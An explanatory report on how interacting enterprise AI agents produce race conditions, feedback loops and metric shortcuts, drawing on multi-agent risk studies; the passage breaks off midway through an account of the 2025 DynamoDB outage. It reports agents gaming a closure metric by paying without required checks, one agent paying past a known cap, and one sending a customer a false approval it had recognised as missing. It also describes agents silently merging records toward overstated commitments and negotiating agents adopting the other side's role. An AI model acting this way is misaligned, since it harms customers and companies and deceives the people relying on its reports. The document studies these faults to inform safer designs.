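# Feedback loops, race conditions and shortcuts in enterprise systems of interacting AI agents

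## What does it mean for a fault to come from the interaction of agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and observes the result. Companies use agents to answer customers, process documents, write code and repair infrastructure. As a company deploys more agents, they start to work with the same customers and records, and what one agent does changes what another finds. This leads to some faults that nobody would find by examining each agent on its own. For example, two agents can each follow their instructions and still overpay a customer between them or overwrite each other's work. Telephone networks, databases and cloud services had faults of this kind long before language models existed.

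*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop and turns its text into actions, and the scaffold adds tools, memory and other services. The loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once or a fixed script that calls a model at set points. An agent decides during the run which records to open and in what order, so its designers cannot list its steps in advance.

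A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect one another's information or actions. They may exchange messages or only read and write the same files. Two running copies of one agent count as two, since each has its own working context. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task or its results to another. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a job into parts and assigns them to other agents. Shared state is any record, file, queue or setting that more than one agent can read or change, such as a customer's payment history.

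*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, describes several common layouts. In one, an orchestrator divides a job among specialised agents that usually see only their own part, so a mistake in the division affects everything downstream. In a looser layout, human resources, finance and IT each run a permanent agent for their own tasks, and the agents interact when they need the same resource. The report's central claim is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Each agent acts on partial information and tends to accept other agents' output without question.

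### One refund workflow, three faults

An invented example shows the different ways such faults can arise. Suppose a company allows each customer at most $40 in goodwill credits per quarter. Support, billing and retention each have an agent that may grant up to $25 without approval. All credits are recorded in one ledger that every agent can read. The $40 cap is an invariant, a condition that must always hold. It is written in the staff handbook, but the payment software does not enforce it.

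The first example is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on an order of events that nobody has controlled. A customer whose parcel came late writes to support and, in the same minute, disputes the charge with billing. The support and billing agents both read the ledger before either has paid, and both find $0. Each correctly concludes that $25 fits under the $40 cap and pays it, so the customer receives $50. If the billing agent had read the ledger a few seconds later, it would have found $25 and paid no more than $15.

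If two agents each read and then pay, their four steps can occur in six orders. In two of these, one agent pays before the other reads, and the cap holds. In the other four, both agents read before either pays, and the payments exceed the cap.

In the feedback loop, each credit leads to the next complaint. The customer complains about the late parcel, and support pays $10. The payment triggers an automatic message that announces the credit and invites the customer to report anything else that went wrong. The customer replies with another problem, which opens a new ticket. An agent treats it as a new matter and pays another $10, and another message goes out. The fifth credit brings the total to $50. Timing plays no part, since every ledger entry is up to date throughout and no two agents act at once.

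A shortcut is a way of meeting a stated measure without doing what the measure was meant to secure. It can happen without a coincidence or a cycle. Over one month, the customer has three unrelated problems, and a different agent handles each one. To protect its money, the company instructs the agents to check the payment history before paying, but it also tells them that it rates them on the number of tickets they close. Checking takes time, while a $20 credit closes almost any ticket. All three agents close their tickets by paying $20 without checking the history, for a total of $60.

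| Fault | What the record of the run contains | Total paid | Repair aimed at the cause | Repair that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Two ledger reads, then two payments | $50 | Make reading and paying one indivisible step | Remind agents to check the history |
| Loop | A credit notice before each new complaint | $50 | Stop the notice from inviting new claims | Lock the ledger during payments |
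| Shortcut | Payments with no ledger read before them | $60 | Change the rating, or block payment until the agent has checked | Lock the ledger during payments |

A manager who sees only the final totals cannot tell these cases apart. The reminder to check the history would not prevent the race, because both agents did check, and locking the ledger would not prevent the shortcut, because the agents paid days apart and never looked at the ledger.

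The company could have the payment software add up the customer's credits and refuse any payment that would take the total over $40, which would hold the cap in all three cases. This is probably the first repair to make, but the software must check the total and pay in a single step, because separate steps would allow the same race. The repair would also leave two of the causes in place. Complaints would keep arriving after the payments stopped, and agents rated on closures could turn to free shipping or replacement goods, which the $40 rule does not count. Many other rules can't be enforced by adding up a ledger, such as a rule that staff may promise a discount only after a committee has approved it.

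The causes can also combine. An agent under pressure to close tickets might reuse an hour-old ledger reading, which is partly a shortcut and partly a stale read (acting on information that another agent has since changed).

### Four criteria for an interaction failure

A cap can be broken without any interaction between agents, for example if one agent pays $60. *EAIR*, an October 2026 study by Ma, Shukla and colleagues from LMU Munich, Microsoft Research and the University of Notre Dame, proposes a test for distinguishing faults caused by interaction from those caused by a single agent.

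They start from the trace of a run, written τ, which holds the messages, tool calls and record changes. To this they add the context K: the policies, permissions and true facts that applied. For each kind of operation they state a property φ that it must preserve. Then φ(τ, K) = 1 if the property held and 0 if it did not, and where the evidence does not settle the matter the case stays unassessed. In the refund example, φ equals 1 as long as the credits to one customer in one quarter add up to $40 or less. An interaction failure has to meet four criteria:

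- **Boundary.** The analyst can name the place where agents or their records met, such as a handoff, a review, a delegation or a series of actions on the same account.
- **Contribution.** That boundary introduced the violation, amplified it, authorised it or let it stand in a way that had consequences. Merely carrying an error along is not enough.
- **Material effect.** The property no longer holds at the endpoint that counts, so φ(τ, K) = 0.
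- **Step-level evidence.** Particular steps in the trace connect the boundary to the effect.

The race meets all four criteria. The agents interacted through the customer's account. Neither $25 payment exceeded the cap alone, but together they did, bringing the ledger to $50. The trace contains both reads and both payments. The loop and the shortcut also meet all four, so the test distinguishes interaction failures from single-agent failures but not from one another. Choosing a remedy requires examining the trace further.

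Ma and colleagues use three cases to show which faults they attribute to the interaction of agents. In a run from their own experiments, earlier credits of $15, $20 and $5 had used up the $40 cap. The billing agent read that total and paid $10 more. A service-recovery agent then read $50 and paid $15, for a final total of $65. No payment exceeded the $20 that each agent could approve alone. This was not a race condition, because both agents read up-to-date totals.

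A fault can count as an interaction failure even if one of the agents broke a rule, because the label requires only that the interaction contributed. For example, an agent that reads $40 and pays anyway has broken a rule, which the study calls informed noncompliance. The study still counts the case as an interaction failure because the damage depended on payments accumulating across several roles.

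The second case concerns personnel data and other restricted records. An assistant passed an employee's question to a specialist agent with wider access, and the specialist returned fields that the employee had no right to see. In 3 of 73 such disclosures, the assistant did not pass the fields on. For these three, the study records an anomaly and an interception but no failure, because the restricted data never reached the employee.

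In the third, hypothetical case, an agent invents a figure and a second agent repeats it word for word, with its source and caveats intact. Ma and colleagues treat this as a single agent's failure that the second agent only passes on. The error can become an interaction failure once a form records the figure as verified, a summary drops the source, or an approval relies on it.

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes an imagined supply chain in which a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000 and a purchasing agent orders materials to match. They class this as a cascading failure of the multi-agent system. Under the stricter test, which requires the boundary between agents to contribute to the fault, the misreading alone would not qualify. The boundary contributed if the purchasing step was supposed to question implausible forecasts, or if it turned a guess into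 a binding order. The stricter test seems more useful for repairs, since it points to a place in the workflow where a control could have worked, but it requires someone to specify beforehand which checks belong where.

The experiments in *EAIR* run in micro-worlds, small simulated workplaces whose rules and facts the researchers know completely. *EAIR* lists thirteen interaction risks and builds a micro-world for each of five: repeated payments, review under authority, handoffs, delegation and routing. Each of these five risks is tested with ten model implementations from a common list that spans seven vendors. Of the 1,158 runs analysed, 528 involve the review of an incident report, including 48 from a supplementary experiment, and only 60 are in the payments world. Another 90 are solo reviews that calibrate how well single agents do. A program scores outcomes it can read directly, such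 as those recorded in a payment ledger, and a fixed language model judges matters of meaning.

In the payments world, agents jointly broke the cap in 47 of the 60 runs. This is strong evidence that the problem occurs under those conditions, but weak evidence about two of the three faults in the refund example, race conditions and feedback loops. The simulated customer opens five tickets in a fixed order over twelve simulated days, so no two service agents pay at the same moment and a race cannot happen. The thirteen listed risks include diverging versions of a shared record, such as when a support agent issues refunds against a balance that finance has already updated, but none of the experiments tests this. Feedback loops are not listed as a separate risk.

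### How companies deploy agents in 2026

How often these faults can arise in practice depends on how many companies have agents that affect one another. In 2025, Reid and colleagues expected direct links between departments, with an agent that processes a new employee coordinating with the agents that provide computer access and set up payroll. A year later, after consulting people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, they reported that multi-agent coordination by design was still rare. They had not yet seen companies deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Products for doing so exist, and in the same report they cite ServiceNow's orchestrator, which coordinates specialised agents across departments.

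Coding is the main exception, because commercial coding agents start their own worker agents to do parts of a task in parallel. Elsewhere in companies, agents that serve different employees mostly interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

Customer-facing agents work under tighter limits. One agent may route a query to a specialist agent, but usually in a single handoff that includes the full original context, and often only one agent is active at a time. Reid and colleagues see little room for misunderstanding in this design. Race conditions are also unlikely within one conversation, but they could still occur between two conversations about the same account.

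These observations come from a selection of firms, and the report thanks ten people for the consultations, so they describe a pattern but can't be used to estimate a percentage. Deloitte surveyed 501 executives, and about 15% reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. Another 43% were expanding their use of agents, and 42% were testing a small number. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports on a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries, in which 9% said their companies use agents that can safely coordinate workflows across different business applications. Executives may define "coordinated" loosely, but both figures are consistent with the Australian consultations.

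However, the data company Databricks found 327% growth in multi-agent workflows on its own platform, according to Techzine's *Multi-agent systems set to dominate IT environments in 2026*. That is slightly more than a fourfold increase, but without the starting level we can't tell whether these workflows are common or rare. The figure also covers only one vendor's customers, mostly during 2025. Connected agents are most likely spreading fast from a low base.

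Companies have also kept people closely involved in agents' work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) drew on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 in-depth interviews. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), it found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. Such a limit would stop many feedback loops early, but the finding is from 2025, and agents can now work for much longer.

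More recent figures show organisations somewhat less willing to let agents act without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents either let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August the share was 56%, still a majority. A drop that large within a month may partly reflect who answered.

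Races and overwritten records can occur even though few agents are deliberately connected, because these faults need only a shared record. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* reports that Salesforce and Deloitte surveyed 1,050 IT decision-makers and found that organisations with more than 1,000 employees use 12 agents on average, while only 27% of their applications are integrated with one another. Twelve agents bought by different departments may work on the same customer account though nobody designed them as a system.

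Some of the agents may not belong to the company. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers becomes part of a larger multi-agent system as soon as a customer sends an agent instead. In the refund example, a customer's agent told to seek compensation could answer every credit notice within seconds, creating a feedback loop in which the company controls only one side.

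## How do agents that react to one another produce feedback loops?

A feedback loop can form between two companies that don't know each other's rules. In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, each used a program that set its price based on the other's. These programs were simple and did not use language models, so the loop is easy to calculate. Eisen recorded the prices in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), after a member of his biology lab tried to buy a spare copy of the out-of-print book *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost well over a million dollars each.

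Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, a rate at which a price doubles roughly every three rounds.

The prices in Eisen's account fit this closely. On his first visit, the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91. From there, two rounds and one more increase by bordeebook would raise the higher price to about $3,536,674, and the next day Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Another eight rounds would bring it within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93. Only the timing does not match exactly, since the first two rounds seem to have taken about a day, while Eisen describes one round per day.

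Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut its competitor. Eisen's preferred explanation for bordeebook is that it did not have the book and would have to buy the other seller's copy to fill an order, so it needed a markup. If the other seller's price had stayed fixed, either program would have adjusted once and stopped.

### Loop gain

The loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each time it passes round the loop. It is the product of the effects of the individual steps. If the gain is G, a disturbance of size d becomes d × Gⁿ after n rounds, so it grows if G is above 1 and fades if G is below 1. The booksellers' prices would rise without limit if bordeebook's multiplier was above 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017, so even a 0.2% markup was enough.

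Growth like this is hard to notice early. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97, still 1.27059 times as much. If both rules had continued from there, profnath's copy would have cost less than $350 after five rounds, a high but plausible price for a rare textbook. It would have taken about 41 rounds to return to $1.73 million.

A loop with a gain below 1 can still be costly. In the refund example, a $10 credit triggers a notice that invites another complaint. If half of the notices lead to another paid complaint, the gain is 0.5 and the average payout is $10 + $5 + $2.50 and so on, which adds up to $20. In general, the average total is the first payment divided by 1 minus the gain. At a gain of 0.9 it would be $100, and at a gain of 1 the payments would continue until something else stopped them. A small change in the wording of the notice could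 therefore change the total substantially.

### Corrections based on old readings

The booksellers' programs pushed prices in one direction. Agents can also create a loop if they act on old information while trying to bring something back to its target.

Suppose a company's website is 100 servers short. Every hour, an agent reads a report and adds 60% of the missing servers, or removes 60% of any surplus. The report is one hour old. If x(t) is the shortage at hour t, and g is the share that the agent corrects, then

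x(t+1) = x(t) − g · x(t−1).

With g = 0.6, the agent overshoots but eventually settles. Suppose another team has deployed an identical agent to watch the same website. Each agent still corrects 60%, so together they correct 120%, and g = 1.2. The table starts with a shortage of 100 that has already lasted an hour. Negative numbers are surpluses.

| Hour | One agent, old report | Two agents, old report | Two agents, current report |
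|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | −20 | −140 | 4 |
| 3 | −44 | −116 | −1 |
| 4 | −32 | 52 | 0 |
| 5 | −6 | 191 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | 129 | 0 |
| 7 | 17 | −101 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | −255 | 0 |

In the first hour, the two agents add 120 servers, which turns the shortage into a surplus of 20. The report still shows a shortage of 100, so they add another 120, which raises the surplus to 140. An hour later, the report shows the surplus of 20, and they remove only 24 servers. Each correction is based on an outdated report and is larger than the reported gap, so the swings keep growing.

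It takes both a second agent and a delayed report to cause this. The last column shows that two agents with a current report overshoot slightly and then settle within a few hours. A single agent settles even with the old report, so a team that tested only its own agent wouldn't find out what happens when a second one joins.

We can find the exact limit by trying a solution of the form x(t) = λᵗ, where λ is the factor of change per hour. This gives λ² − λ + g = 0. When g is above 0.25, the solutions are complex numbers of size √g, so the shortage swings back and forth, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √g each hour. For one agent, √0.6 is about 0.77, so the swings shrink. For two agents, √1.2 is about 1.10, so they grow by about 10% an hour. If the report is one hour old, the website settles only if g is below 1. The limit falls to about 0.62 if the report is two hours old,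 and to about 0.45 if it is three hours old. With a three-hour-old report, even a single agent with g = 0.6 produces growing swings, although the agent itself hasn't changed.

An engineer can look up g in the code of a conventional program, but a language-model agent may have no fixed g. The agent decides how many servers to add after reading the report, and its decision may change if the report describes the shortage as urgent. To estimate its g, someone has to run the agent many times and measure what it does.

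Supply chains have the same structure, because goods arrive days or weeks after a buyer orders them. A buyer who forgets about the orders already on their way will order too much and then too little. The resulting swings tend to get larger further up the chain, and managers call them the bullwhip effect.

### Retries and overloads that outlast their cause

Programs often repeat a failed call because many failures are brief. When several layers of software each retry, the calls multiply. Suppose an agent asks an order service about a delivery, the order service asks an inventory service, and the inventory service asks a database. The agent and the two services each make up to three attempts before reporting a failure. If the database is down, the agent calls the order service three times, each of those calls leads to three calls to the inventory service, and each of these leads to three calls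 to the database. One question produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls, and a fourth layer that also made three attempts would raise the total to 81.

An agent can add a layer of retries that nobody configured. After the harness uses up its own retries and returns an error, the model may respond by calling the same tool again.

Retries create a feedback loop when calls fail because a service is overloaded, since each retry adds to the load and causes more failures. Suppose a service can handle 100 calls a second and normally receives 60. Callers wait a few seconds for an answer and make up to three attempts. A short burst of traffic fills the queue until every answer arrives too late, so the service spends all its time on calls that the callers have already abandoned. Every request then fails three times, which turns 60 requests a second into 180 calls, and the queue keeps growing after the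 burst ends.

In 2021, Bronson and colleagues introduced the term metastable failure for overloads of this kind, which continue after their trigger is gone. In the example, each new request still causes three calls, so the queue would shrink only if new requests fell below about 33 a second. The service can no longer keep up with the normal load of 60 a second, which it handled easily before the overload. To recover, operators have to turn customers away for a while or switch off the retries.

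This could happen at a company that gives many agents access to an old internal system, since agents can repeat a failed call much faster and more persistently than employees would.

### Conversations between language-model agents

The loops described so far could occur between any programs. Language models add other kinds, because the text one agent writes becomes part of what the other reads before it replies.

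The simplest feedback loop is an exchange that doesn't end. A conversation between a person and a chatbot ends when the person stops writing, but two agents that answer every message, even a thank-you, need an explicit rule for stopping. The amount of text the agents process grows faster than the number of messages, because a model usually rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If every message is 200 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), the agents reread 9,000 tokens over ten messages and 990,000, or 110 times as many, over a hundred.

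Agents can also pass a task around in a loop. One of the thirteen risks that Ma and colleagues define is a check that no role takes on, because each agent has it recorded as another's responsibility. Procurement, legal and finance agents might pass a difficult contract back and forth for this reason, until the case closes without the check or circulates indefinitely. Ma and colleagues did not build a micro-world for this risk, so their results don't show how often it occurs.

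There is much more evidence about agents that agree with each other too readily. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) had an agent representing a customer negotiate with one representing a seller over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent had private instructions, its own tools and a private description of which outcomes were worth most to it, and the two shared only the text of their messages. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer agent with three sellers and collected more than 2,500 conversations.

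In many of these conversations, the customer agent abandoned its assigned role and adopted its partner's, which the researchers call echoing. In one hotel negotiation, the customer agent began to write like a hotel employee and proposed a package, which the hotel agent then accepted. Seller agents echoed less often. To count the cases, the researchers had a language model read each full conversation and look for the first message that did not fit the agent's role. The model agreed with human reviewers in about 91% of a sample of 150 conversations.

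Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% across models and also varied by setting. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply-chain negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% in all three settings, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. More time to reason hardly helped, as reasoning models averaged 32.8% and the others 37.7%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ so much that it is hard to guess how current ones would do.

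A company that only checked whether its agents completed their tasks would not notice echoing. About 93% of the conversations ended in a deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those, so every case they found would have counted as a completed task.

Salesforce has described echoing as a feedback loop. In its article *The A2A Semantic Layer*, Adam Earle, who leads the research, attributes echoing to two friendly and accommodating systems that "agree with each other endlessly". In the article's example, a customer's agent tries to return a pair of shoes but ends up agreeing that the customer should keep them, pay a 25% restocking fee anyway and perhaps buy a second pair. A separate Salesforce article calls this a case study, but the original introduces it as a scenario from "the not-too-distant future", so it should not count as an incident.

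The experiments only partly support the idea of a loop. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average and became more likely as a conversation went on, which we would expect if each agreeable message made the next one more likely. But Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that the model might also lose track of its instructions as the text gets longer, which would not require a loop. Replacing the seller with a fixed script would help distinguish the two explanations. If the customer agent drifted just as often, the mutual influence would matter little. The agents also did not agree endlessly, as conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, compared with 8.7 for the rest, though the experiment limited each agent to 12 turns.

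Clearer instructions did not solve the problem. One prompt told the customer agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue, but susceptible models still echoed. Reminding the agents of their roles every few turns disrupted the conversation. Requiring each reply to begin with a field stating the agent's own role worked best. It reduced echoing to about 9%, but both sides must support the fixed message format. The test left out the Gemini models, which had trouble combining tools with this format, so the 9% does not include the model with the highest echoing rate.

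The supply-chain negotiations had the lowest rates for nearly all models, but we can learn little from them about the bullwhip effect because each conversation ended with one purchase. An experiment on ordering would have to track stock levels over many rounds, with delays between order and delivery.

### Records that feed a second pass

Agents that never talk to each other can still form a loop through the company's records. One agent writes a summary, others copy parts of it into a database and a forecast, and a later summary draws on both. An early misunderstanding can then look like an established fact.

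Ma and colleagues tested a workflow of this kind in which a customer wants an 18% discount on a contract renewal. In a meeting, a finance manager says that, based on the numbers, they are personally inclined to support it. Only the pricing committee can approve the discount, and nobody has asked it to. One agent reads the meeting transcript and writes a summary of the deal. Other agents then update the customer database, prepare the sales forecast and draft an email to the customer, and a sales agent decides whether to send the email. The workflow makes two passes. Only the first agent sees the transcript, and the rest see only what other agents have written.

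The database makes it hard to keep an accurate record. Its status field has only four values, none of which means that a manager likes the idea but the committee hasn't seen it. The notes field rejects anything over 200 characters.

In the first round, only 3 of 146 summaries misstated whether someone had approved the discount, compared with 43 of 150 database entries. In the second round, 38 of 96 summaries (40%) misstated it. The first-round summaries were less accurate than their low error count suggests, because 137 of the 146 dropped the tentative wording from the manager's opinion, without yet claiming that anyone had approved the discount.

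Fewer runs have a second-round summary, so the two rates cover different sets of runs. That difference can't explain the whole increase. Even if the 54 missing summaries had all been correct, the second-round rate would have been 38 of 150, or 25%, compared with 2% in the first round.

It is less clear how much of the increase comes from the loop. The study did not include a second round that started with corrected records, which would have shown how much the old errors contribute. The agents could also request a real approval during the run, so some of the second-round errors may be summaries that omit an approval that was given. In one run, the approver confirmed the discount, but a later summary still said that nobody had contacted the committee. The account owner filed a second request, and the approver replied that an identical one had already gone through.

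How agents handle contradictions may explain why false approvals survive. In 50 runs, an agent had to combine the summary and the database when they disagreed. It chose the version that sounded closer to a final commitment in 41 runs and the more cautious one in 9, and it never reported the contradiction. An error that overstates an approval is therefore likely to survive a merge, often replacing a correct but more cautious statement.

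In 38 of the 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. In one of these runs, an agent recognised that the approval was missing but later sent the false claim anyway. Wrong information appeared at some point in 96 runs, but in 60 of them the agents stopped it before it reached the customer, most often when the sales agent decided whether to send the email.

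### What the remedies cost

Engineers have several standard ways to control feedback loops, and the examples above show where each of them works.

Damping means making each correction smaller. If the two server agents each corrected 30% of the gap instead of 60%, they would behave like the single agent and the swings would die out. At a combined 25%, the shortage would fall from 100 to 75, 50 and then 31 without ever becoming a surplus. However, the shortage would shrink more slowly at first, with half of it remaining after two hours, when the single agent at 60% has already eliminated it. The right setting also depends on how many agents are correcting the same gap, so it may no longer be right when another team adds an agent.

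Damping, or moving prices in smaller steps, would have slowed the booksellers' price increases but not stopped them. If bordeebook had moved only halfway to its intended price each time, the loop gain would have been (1 + 1.268)/2, or about 1.13, and the price would have doubled every five or six rounds instead of every three. Smaller steps help agents that overshoot a target, but the booksellers' pricing rules gave them no price to settle at.

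When old information is the problem, agents can wait until they have seen the effect of their last action. If both server agents acted only every second hour, the report would already include their previous correction. The original shortage would be down to 4 servers by hour three, even with g = 1.2. However, the agents might take an extra hour to respond to a new shortage.

A hop limit stops a task after it has passed between agents a certain number of times. It works well against endless exchanges, but the limit is hard to choose. In the echoing experiments, agents began to lose their roles at about turn eight, so a limit of six turns would prevent much of the drift. It would also cut off many normal negotiations, which took nearly nine turns on average, and a person would then have to finish them. Agents can also get around a hop limit by accident. In the refund loop, each complaint opens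 a new ticket, so a counter attached to the ticket would reset each time. The company would have to count hops by customer instead.

Budgets limit the total money, calls or computing time that a loop can consume. In the overload example, the callers could agree to limit retries to 10% of their normal traffic. The 60 requests a second would then lead to at most 66 calls a second, and the service could recover after the burst. During a brief fault, though, most failed requests would not get a retry that might have succeeded. Allowing retries in only one of the three layers would reduce the 27 database calls to three, but if that layer is the agent, each retry repeats all the steps below it. Similarly, the $40 cap on credits stops the refund loop, but it also prevents a customer with a genuine new problem from receiving a credit for the rest of the quarter.

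In the discount workflow, Ma and colleagues told agents to prefer the more cautious version whenever two records disagreed. The customer received a false status in 5 of 30 runs, compared with 9 of 30 without this rule, and the agents sent 21 emails in both cases. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Removing the time pressure also reduced the number of runs with a false status to 5, but the agents then sent only 13 emails. Adding fields to the database did not help, and the agents sent 12 false emails in 30 runs. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agents took the completed fields as evidence of a review.

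The remaining remedy is to give each variable a single owner. One agent would control the number of servers, and the others could only send it requests. This brings g back to 0.6, however many teams watch the website. For the discount, only the pricing committee's own system would be able to change the approval status, and every other document would have to quote that status. Ma and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest it would help. When they strengthened the check before the sales agent sends the email and ran the workflow another 20 times with one model, three emails were still false. In these runs, a stale summary had replaced a later, genuine approval, or an earlier document had turned an open request into an approved one, and there was no authoritative record to show whether the discount had been approved.

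A single owner becomes a bottleneck, and its failures and mistakes affect everyone who depends on it. Single ownership also can't break a loop that runs through variables with different owners. Each bookseller already had sole control of its own price, but Eisen observed that they lacked a sanity check on the prices their programs produced. A maximum price would have stopped the climb, though someone would have had to choose it and raise it if the book really became that valuable.

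## How do race conditions arise when each agent acts correctly?

A race condition needs only two badly timed actions to do damage, while a feedback loop usually needs several rounds. In the refund example, the support and billing agents both checked the ledger and applied the $40 cap correctly, yet they paid $50 between them. Each relied on the ledger staying the same while it decided.

The overlap caused the problem if the agents could not have reached the same result by working one after the other. Here, the total would have stayed within $40 whichever agent went first, so the overlap was the cause. Database engineers call overlapping work serializable if its result matches what the tasks would produce when run one at a time in at least one order.

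### Four kinds of race

The simplest kind is a stale read. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describe two coding agents that share a set of files:

1. Agent A reads the file `utils.py`, which contains a function called `f_A`.
2. A starts writing new code in `main.py` that calls `f_A`.
3. While A is still working, agent B renames the function to `func_A` and saves `utils.py`.
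4. A saves `main.py`, which now calls a function that no longer exists.

A's code was correct for the file it had read, and B was allowed to rename the function. If B had finished first, A would have used the new name, and if A had finished first, B could have found the call and changed it too.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives an exact condition for this fault. A must read a record before B writes to it, and B must write before A commits its own work:

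A's read < B's write < A's write.

B must also have changed the value, since saving the same content again does no harm. The condition can hold even if the agents take turns, as long as A still relies on something it read in an earlier turn.

In a lost update, both agents change the same record. Yang and colleagues give the example of one agent speeding up a function while another fixes a bug elsewhere in the same file. Suppose both start from version 7. The first agent saves the whole file as version 8. The second, still working from version 7, then saves its own copy as version 9, which contains the bug fix and the old, slow function. Neither agent receives an error, and the tests may pass because the slow function gives correct answers. If the second agent's tool had replaced only the lines that agent changed, the file would have kept both improvements.

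A correction can also arrive after work has begun. Suppose one agent sends a plan to several others, then a second agent notices a mistake and sends a correction. Agents that have already started will follow the old plan, while the rest follow the new one. In an invented example by Khan, a flight-booking agent reads 14 June as the date of a trip and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the traveller changes the date to 21 June through another agent, but the flight agent still books the 14th. If a hotel agent then reads the new date, the traveller ends up with a flight and a hotel a week apart. Messaging the flight agent directly might not have helped, because a model usually can't take in a new message while it is generating a reply.

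The fourth kind, write skew, occurs when two changes are each valid alone but together break a rule. Suppose a company keeps two copies of its customer database and requires at least one of them to stay online. A cost-saving agent sees that both are running and shuts down the first. At the same time, a maintenance agent sees that both are running and takes the second offline for an update. The agents changed different records, so neither overwrote the other's work, but both copies are now offline.

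The refund race is also a write skew, because the ledger ends up with two genuine $25 entries that together exceed the cap. If the ledger stored only a running total, the race would be a lost update instead. Each agent would read $0 and write $25, so the ledger would show $25 even though the customer had received $50.

Checking more carefully may not prevent write skew. In the coding example, B might search all the files for calls to `f_A` before renaming it. The search would find nothing in `main.py`, because A has not saved its code yet. Each agent would have checked the right things, but before the other saved its change.

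### Why slow reasoning matters

All four faults become more likely as more time passes between reading something and acting on it. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model reasons for seconds or minutes, whereas a simple tool call takes milliseconds. While an agent reasons, other agents can change the records it is reasoning about.

Suppose that others write to a record r times per minute on average, and that an agent takes T minutes from reading the record to acting on it. We expect rT writes in that time. If the writes are independent of one another and of the agent's own timing, the chance that none occurs is exp(−rT). The chance of a stale read is therefore

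P = 1 − exp(−rT).

With one write every ten minutes, r is 0.1 per minute. If an agent thinks for two minutes, rT is 0.2 and the chance of a write during that time is 18%. For a conventional database transaction that takes 50 milliseconds, the chance is 0.008%, or about 1 in 12,000. If each ran 100 times a day, the agent would encounter the fault about 18 times a day and the transaction about once every four months.

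| Time from reading to acting | One write per hour | One write per ten minutes | One write per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 1.7% | 15% |
| 2 minutes | 3.3% | 18% | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 39% | 95% | nearly 100% |

The last row matters because T can cover much more than a single spell of reasoning. A coding agent may read a file at the start of a task and rely on it dozens of steps later. A faster model that cuts T from two minutes to 12 seconds reduces the risk from 18% to 2%. But if the company uses the extra speed to let agents write to the same records ten times as often, the risk returns to 18%.

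The assumption of independent writes is often wrong. One write every ten minutes is 144 a day. If all of them fell within four busy hours, the chance of a stale read would be 70% during those hours and zero for the rest of the day. In the refund example, one late parcel triggers both agents, so billing is especially likely to issue a payment while support is deciding, and the formula would underestimate the risk. It would overestimate the risk at a company that never lets two agents handle the same customer at once.

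A stale read also doesn't always change what the agent does. Khan tested this by giving agents the same task with the old value and with the new one. Agents setting the priority of a support ticket changed their decision in 150 of 200 cases. In runs from other simulated workflows, the result depended on the agent's role. Agents that reviewed a document changed their decision in all 43 cases, and agents that resolved tickets did so in 18 of 33. Agents that wrote a definition never did in 100 cases, because they didn't depend on what they had read. But in all of these workflow runs, the agent had read a record that was still empty, so they are weak evidence about agents that act on a plausible but outdated value.

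### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

A race condition in conventional automation programs, not language-model agents, caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how the programs disabled DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, in the Northern Virginia region.

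The fault arose in the system that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records, which tell other computers the network addresses of a service. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan for these records. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. On the night of 19 October, the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied and began to apply it. Unusual delays forced it to retry several updates.
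2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
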